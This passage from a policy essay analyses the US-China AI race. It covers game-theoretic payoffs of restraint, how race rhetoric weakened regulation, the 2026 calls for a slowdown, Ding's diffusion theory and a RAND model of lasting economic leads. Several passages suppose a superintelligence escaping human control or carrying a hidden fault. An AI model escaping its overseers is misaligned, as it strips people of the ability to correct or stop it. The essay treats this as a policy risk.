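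They also fear that whoever controlled the system could stage a coup at home. Racing would increase this risk, because a project run quickly and in secret gives the public and Congress little chance to set limits on it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Sarah Kreps disagrees in the Perry World House collection. She thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the main danger, so getting through it faster could make relations more stable.

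### What happens if only one side holds back

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

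Let *p* be the probability that the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than one ninth, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

But the threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% sure that China would hold back, and if it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Game theory can't determine the right number. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a high one, since he thinks a democracy that won with a good lead could make the world safe. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or a coup.

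Their own example also shows how holding back can fail when only one side does it. Suppose the United States thinks its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision. So would counting the risks of war or a coup, which the example ignores, if they added more than ten percentage points to the risk of building.

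The case for restraint depends mostly on verification. States often reject arms control because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most, since it would need enormous data centres and neither economy depends on it yet. They concede that better algorithms could change this. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, people will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so inspection may work only for a limited time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team takes more risks when it learns that a rival is close, so inspectors would need to confirm that a country was holding back without revealing how quickly it could catch up.

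### How talk of a race could start one

Talk of an AI race might do damage even if nobody is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They wrote the paper in November 2017, a few months after China published its AI plan.

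Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests one way race talk could weaken caution. A government that hears every day that defeat would end its way of life will come to regard defeat as worse, which raises enmity. If talk alone raised the follower's enmity from 0.25 to 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would go from a 20% chance of disaster to an 80% chance, although neither side's technology had changed.

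Race talk also reinforces itself through a security dilemma. When American officials announce a race, Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to dominate China, so they give Chinese laboratories more support. American officials then cite that support as proof of the race. In 2019 an article on the think tank CNAS's website argued that the perception of a race would push every country to deploy unsafe systems, which made it a greater danger than falling behind.

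Some evidence of this effect comes from China. In summer 2025, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan while the World AI Conference met in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for those in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand by an American researcher, but it fits the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would expect.

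Chinese leaders also use competitive language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies. It connects such language to China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing. But the final rules kept security assessments and strict control of content, and Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. The effect of American race talk is also hard to separate from that of American chip controls, which would have alarmed China even if Washington had never mentioned a race. China's continued emphasis on using AI in industry suggests that race talk has not yet produced an all-out race to superintelligence.

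### China as an argument against regulation

The effect on American lawmaking is better documented. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned, according to Transformer, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though this does not show that the warning persuaded him.

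Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks cited the Chinese model to defend the decision, saying that Biden's order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a larger bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose an arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI had already told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google had asked for a federal law overriding state laws on the most advanced models. Despite these arguments, Congress did not enact the ban.

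Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," in which a country gives up safety rules now to win and expects to repair the damage later. He thinks this reasoning depends on three mistaken assumptions.

One assumption behind the argument for a race is that a lead will last. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence against a long commercial lead, but a weaker objection to Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI is improving itself.

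Another claim is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can help companies. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and a review he cites found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. This is reason to doubt that rules severely harm companies, but it can't tell us how much a safety test would cost an AI laboratory. If Abiri is right, Armstrong and colleagues are too pessimistic in assuming that every precaution slows development.

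Abiri also disputes that deregulation makes a country more secure. His objection, which does not depend on superintelligence, is that without oversight, criminals and hostile states get easier access to tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, whichever country is ahead in AI.

The plan to repair the damage later also depends on knowing when the race is over. An article in Lawfare points out that the space race ended with a landing on the Moon, whereas AI has no such finish line. Without one, companies can always argue that it is too early for rules.

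These advertisements, speeches and submissions show that people often cited China to argue against regulation, but any effect on lawmakers is an inference. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the wording by describing AI development differently to similar groups of people and comparing their support for safety rules.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that an American pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri recounts. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and Axios (December 2026), in "AI leaders beg", reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his appeal. Pressure for a slowdown had begun that July, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort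 to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

Amodei still opposes a general pause. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Graylin's estimate of a two-to-three-month American lead is right, one such wait could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or the wait delayed only a small part of the work. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model faces a similar choice, since it can spend only as much time on safety as its rival allows.

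Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. His suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could keep the leader ahead. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's training runs, and the same laboratory heads had once found the race with China very useful. Their change of position is at least some evidence that they take the danger seriously.

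Race talk has not stopped the White House from accepting some precautions. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release. But in September Trump answered calls for a slowdown with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. In early October Trump announced a voluntary accord with six large technology companies. The administration has mostly asked companies to cooperate, whereas Amodei wants the law to compel them.

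American policy on talks with China has shifted several times. In the spring of 2026, the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Around the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down such cooperation in October despite progress at a summit with Xi. By November he was speaking of the "joint guardrails" that he and Xi had agreed on.

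That month Trump also said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, "Trump says AI risks can be managed..."). Amodei's waiting period might not meet that condition if only American companies had to observe it. If Chinese laboratories also had to wait, and each government could check on the other, the United States would lose much less of its lead.

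## Whether diffusion makes being first matter less

A wait of two or three months matters much only if a lead of that length is a large advantage. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks such a lead is usually not a large advantage for a technology like AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country rises by using a new general-purpose technology across its whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less.

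Ding wrote the book to challenge leading-sector theory, the tradition of Modelski and Thompson. In an interview with ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, he said that leading-sector theorists expect a new industry to bring economic gains early, while one country still has it nearly to itself, but he finds that general-purpose technologies take about four decades to raise productivity much. According to *Engines of Power* (2021), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, the main gains from electricity came only after factories gave each machine its own motor, instead of driving them all from one central engine through shafts and belts, as steam-powered factories had done.

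This kind of adaptation has to happen in thousands of workplaces, so Ding expects the best adopters to gain more than the inventors. He also expects growth to come from many industries, rather than the one or two emphasized by leading-sector theory. A country whose productivity grows faster than its rivals' for decades becomes the richest and then turns its wealth into military and political power.

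Adoption requires people who can fit the technology to a particular mill, farm or office. Ding calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". It included night lectures at mechanics' institutes in the First Industrial Revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age. He thinks many average engineers do more for a country than a few brilliant ones.

### Britain, the United States and Japan

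Thompson credits Britain's rise to cotton and iron. In an interview, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Ding plays down cotton and attributes Britain's lead to the gradual spread of iron machinery throughout the economy. France produced major inventions too, but Britain had more people with some mechanical training.

Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led the world in chemistry, and ambitious American chemists went there for their doctorates. Yet the United States overtook Britain in productivity. American manufacturers spread the use of interchangeable parts to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products, and land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers all over the country.

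Japan is the most useful case, because leading-sector theory seems to predict the wrong result. In the 1980s Japanese companies took much of the market for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Japanese productivity reached about 90% of the American level, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding blames the stall partly on slow adoption of computers. Japan trained software engineers at a few elite centres, while many American universities taught computer science and attracted students from abroad. He accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also mattered.

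In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues in *Asia Policy*, David Kang offers a simpler explanation, pointing out that Japan had far fewer people than the United States and blaming its later stagnation on a failure to reform. Ding replies that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, and that Japan's output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level.

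That makes Japan a serious rival, but it had only about half as many people as the United States. It would have needed roughly twice America's output per person to have the larger economy, so its failure to overtake the United States is poor evidence for Ding's theory. The stall in Japan's productivity is better evidence, although the missing reforms Kang describes could also explain it.

### China's diffusion deficit

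Ding (2023) argued in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those for producing technology and those for spreading it, then averaged each country's world rankings in each group. He also compared countries on cloud computing and AI teaching.

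| Measure | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average world rank for innovation, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank for diffusion, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |
| Cloud adoption rate among firms, 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |

Ding cites the Soviet Union as a warning, because it had plenty of scientists and research money but could not spread computers through its planned economy. He thinks China does much better, but that it also has too much central control.

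These figures predate ChatGPT and the AI+ Initiative, which is meant to address the weakness Ding describes. Newer measures are hard to interpret. China installed more industrial robots in 2022 than the rest of the world combined, but Ding told ITIF that the number per worker is less impressive and that some factories use their robots badly. His host, Robert Atkinson, answered that robots save less money where wages are low, and that China has a lot of them for a country with its wages. Victor Seow, a historian in the *Asia Policy* roundtable, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption, and China's ranking in robot use depends on the answer.

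Ding also told the senators that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months" and that the American lead should endure. By April 2026, Chan put the gap at several months. Ding was too optimistic about the American lead, but his broader theory allows for leading laboratories to catch up quickly. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Inside China's AI Strategy*, in April 2025, he cited research on rich countries which found that innovations now reach a leading firm in a second country sooner than they used to, but take longer to spread through the rest of the economy. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match an American model within months, while most Chinese factories could take years to make good use of either model.

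### Whether AI will follow the same pattern

Daniel Drezner objects in the roundtable that Ding can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that politicians rarely plan for gains decades away. Ding replies that patents can give early signs, because researchers can count how many fields mention a technology. He adds that leaders can at least use his theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would join the American workforce.

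Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which training institutions work before he knows which countries succeeded. He concedes that he has not, and suggests that decentralised systems may adapt best. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and might drive its own diffusion. His reply does not address that question. Much of the forty-year delay came from people learning new skills and reorganising their work. If AI can do the engineers' part of that, the delay could be far shorter.

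Even if Ding is right about growth, his theory does not refute Aschenbrenner. Ding told the Senate that his argument has less bearing on military power, though *Engines of Power* extends it to armies using the example of electricity. Armies mostly used electricity for communications, transport, logistics and coastal defence, not for the electric rays that people in the late nineteenth century imagined sweeping battlefields. This precedent is a reason to expect slow military gains from AI, but AI may be able to do research on improving itself, which electricity could not.

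Ding has separate reasons for doubting a sudden advantage. On the podcast, he said that scenarios of runaway self-improvement make sense "in Google Docs and in speculation" but lack empirical evidence. He argued that even a data centre full of artificial geniuses would only produce ideas, and that other countries would soon have geniuses of their own, just as several countries developed the electric dynamo at about the same time. He acknowledged that he is not a technical expert and might be wrong.

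A month before the podcast, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had published some evidence about the speed of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper found that the best model succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people about an hour. The length of task that the best models could complete at that success rate had been doubling about every seven months.

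That is evidence of fast improvement, but a runaway lead also requires the gap between countries to widen. If both countries' models double their task length every seven months, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long, and a year later the ratio is still 1.3. If both improved faster, the ratio would be larger but still constant. The leader would pull away only if its doubling time stayed shorter than its rival's. METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, so they do not test whether AI can choose a good research direction or how much each discovery speeds up the next.

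Ding's other argument is that cyberattacks on many critical systems require someone on the ground to plug in a device, because those systems have no connection to outside networks. His example is Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Writing its code cost little compared with gathering intelligence and building replicas of the sites. He also expects AI to help defenders find their own weak points.

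The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can break into simulated computer networks. Success in every test would not show that a model could reach computers that are physically isolated from other networks, recruit an insider or disable an entire nuclear force at once. If Stuxnet's costs are typical, AI that writes attack code reduces the cost of the cheapest part of such an operation.

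But Ding's argument covers only systems that are cut off from outside networks. Armies also depend on many connected systems, and an attacker may not need anyone on site to reach them.

### How advances reach rivals

A lead also shrinks when rivals copy the leader's work. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several ways this happens. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's freely available Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

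Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Sometimes knowing that an approach works is enough to help rivals reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but revealed little about how it had built the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson conclude that if the United States races ahead in AI, China may advance faster too, and that espionage would make this more likely.

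Stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, are strong counterexamples to the idea that diffusion makes being first matter less. A few countries have kept their lead in both for decades. Both depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. AI depends on advanced chips, so a country can copy an algorithm and still lack the machines to run it on a large scale.

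Most of these examples also involve research or models that companies had released. A laboratory that kept its best system for its own research would give rivals no answers to train on, although spies might still steal the system. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could produce a lasting lead if its returns were exponential. But they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and think rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Catching up could still take four months, as it did with o1, and Aschenbrenner thinks a four-month lead might be enough.

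### How wide use could entrench a leader

Diffusion from one country to another helps followers, but diffusion inside the leading country could make its lead permanent. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models this possibility with two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, extent of deployment and amount of hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means the two economies are equal on that measure.

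In the simplest case, both economies have enough hardware and investment responds quickly. Two equations then describe what happens after the initial head start ends:

- Yearly change in the technology gap = *β* × deployment gap − *a* × technology gap
- Yearly change in the deployment gap = *ρ* × technology gap − *d* × deployment gap

Here *a* and *d* are the rates at which each gap would close on its own, as the follower copies and catches up. The leader learns how to improve its AI from wide use, at a rate *β*, and better AI leads to wider use, at a rate *ρ*. If *a* and *d* are both positive, the follower catches up when *βρ* < *ad*, and the leader pulls away when *βρ* > *ad*.

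Suppose both gaps would close at 20% a year, so *ad* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are each 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are each 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though its technology keeps spreading. In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap widens on its own, so *a* is negative and the leader pulls away whatever the other values are.

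A shortage of hardware limits deployment, which at first holds the leader back. But a richer leader can buy more chips and data centres, use more AI, learn from using it and become richer still. If that happens, the shortage hurts the follower more than the leader.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower was on course to catch up in about 21% of them. In 28%, the leader was pulling away but was less than 100 times richer after 20 years, and about 1.3 times richer on average. In the remaining 51%, the leader was at least 100 times richer.

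| Head start and speed of investment | Follower catches up | Leader pulls away, under 100 times richer | Leader at least 100 times richer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not the odds of each outcome in the real world. In about five-eighths of the range for technology, a technology gap reinforces itself by assumption. He had no historical data for *β* or *ρ* and let each vary from 0 to 1. He also notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, some of the cases in which the gap grows forever would instead end in a very large but finite gap.

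Across the rows, a longer head start made the final gap bigger but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. Whether a lead lasts depends on the feedbacks, and if they are strong enough, even a small lead grows.

Of the 2,024 runs that ended with a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Almost all the others came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two came from the loop between use and improvement alone. Wide deployment can therefore entrench a leader without self-improving AI, but it rarely produced a gap this large. Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, so this is a model of economic dominance and offers little evidence about a military advantage won in months.

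Sytsma also let the follower act against the leader once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength policy of restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% of the cases with one. A follower that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to act early, before it can be sure one is coming.

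For the model, Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, that it stays under control and that nobody misuses it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, a leader who hurries risks losing control of the AI. If a system had a hidden fault, the wide use that makes Sytsma's leader rich would also spread the fault.

### Competing to spread AI

If wide use brings power, governments can race to spread AI as well as to invent it. David Sacks's goal of a world that runs on American technology already calls for this kind of race, although Ding would probably run it differently. Ding associates counting exports with leading-sector theory, and his own proposals are for adoption at home, including AI courses at community colleges and vouchers that help small firms learn from leading ones. By his reasoning, a foreign factory that uses American AI well may gain more than the company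 that sold it.

Sytsma's model offers a better argument for exports, since foreign customers could give the leader income for new hardware and experience that improves its AI. It also suggests that shutting a rival out of other countries' markets is a weak defence. Without an intelligence explosion, this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 10% to 19% of cases, depending on how strong it was.

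American companies will face Chinese competition in these markets. Arbel and Tokson note that customers care about price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, and that a shortage of chips has forced Chinese laboratories to become efficient. Many of these laboratories also release models that anyone can download and adapt. China also makes some AI chips. Ding told the senators that Huawei had trained a language model on its Ascend chips by 2021, though apparently with much less computing power than experts would recommend. If those chips improve, buyers may be able to get both the model and the hardware from China. This competition gives American companies a reason to sell quickly and cheaply, even if they do not believe that a few months' lead in superintelligence would be decisive.
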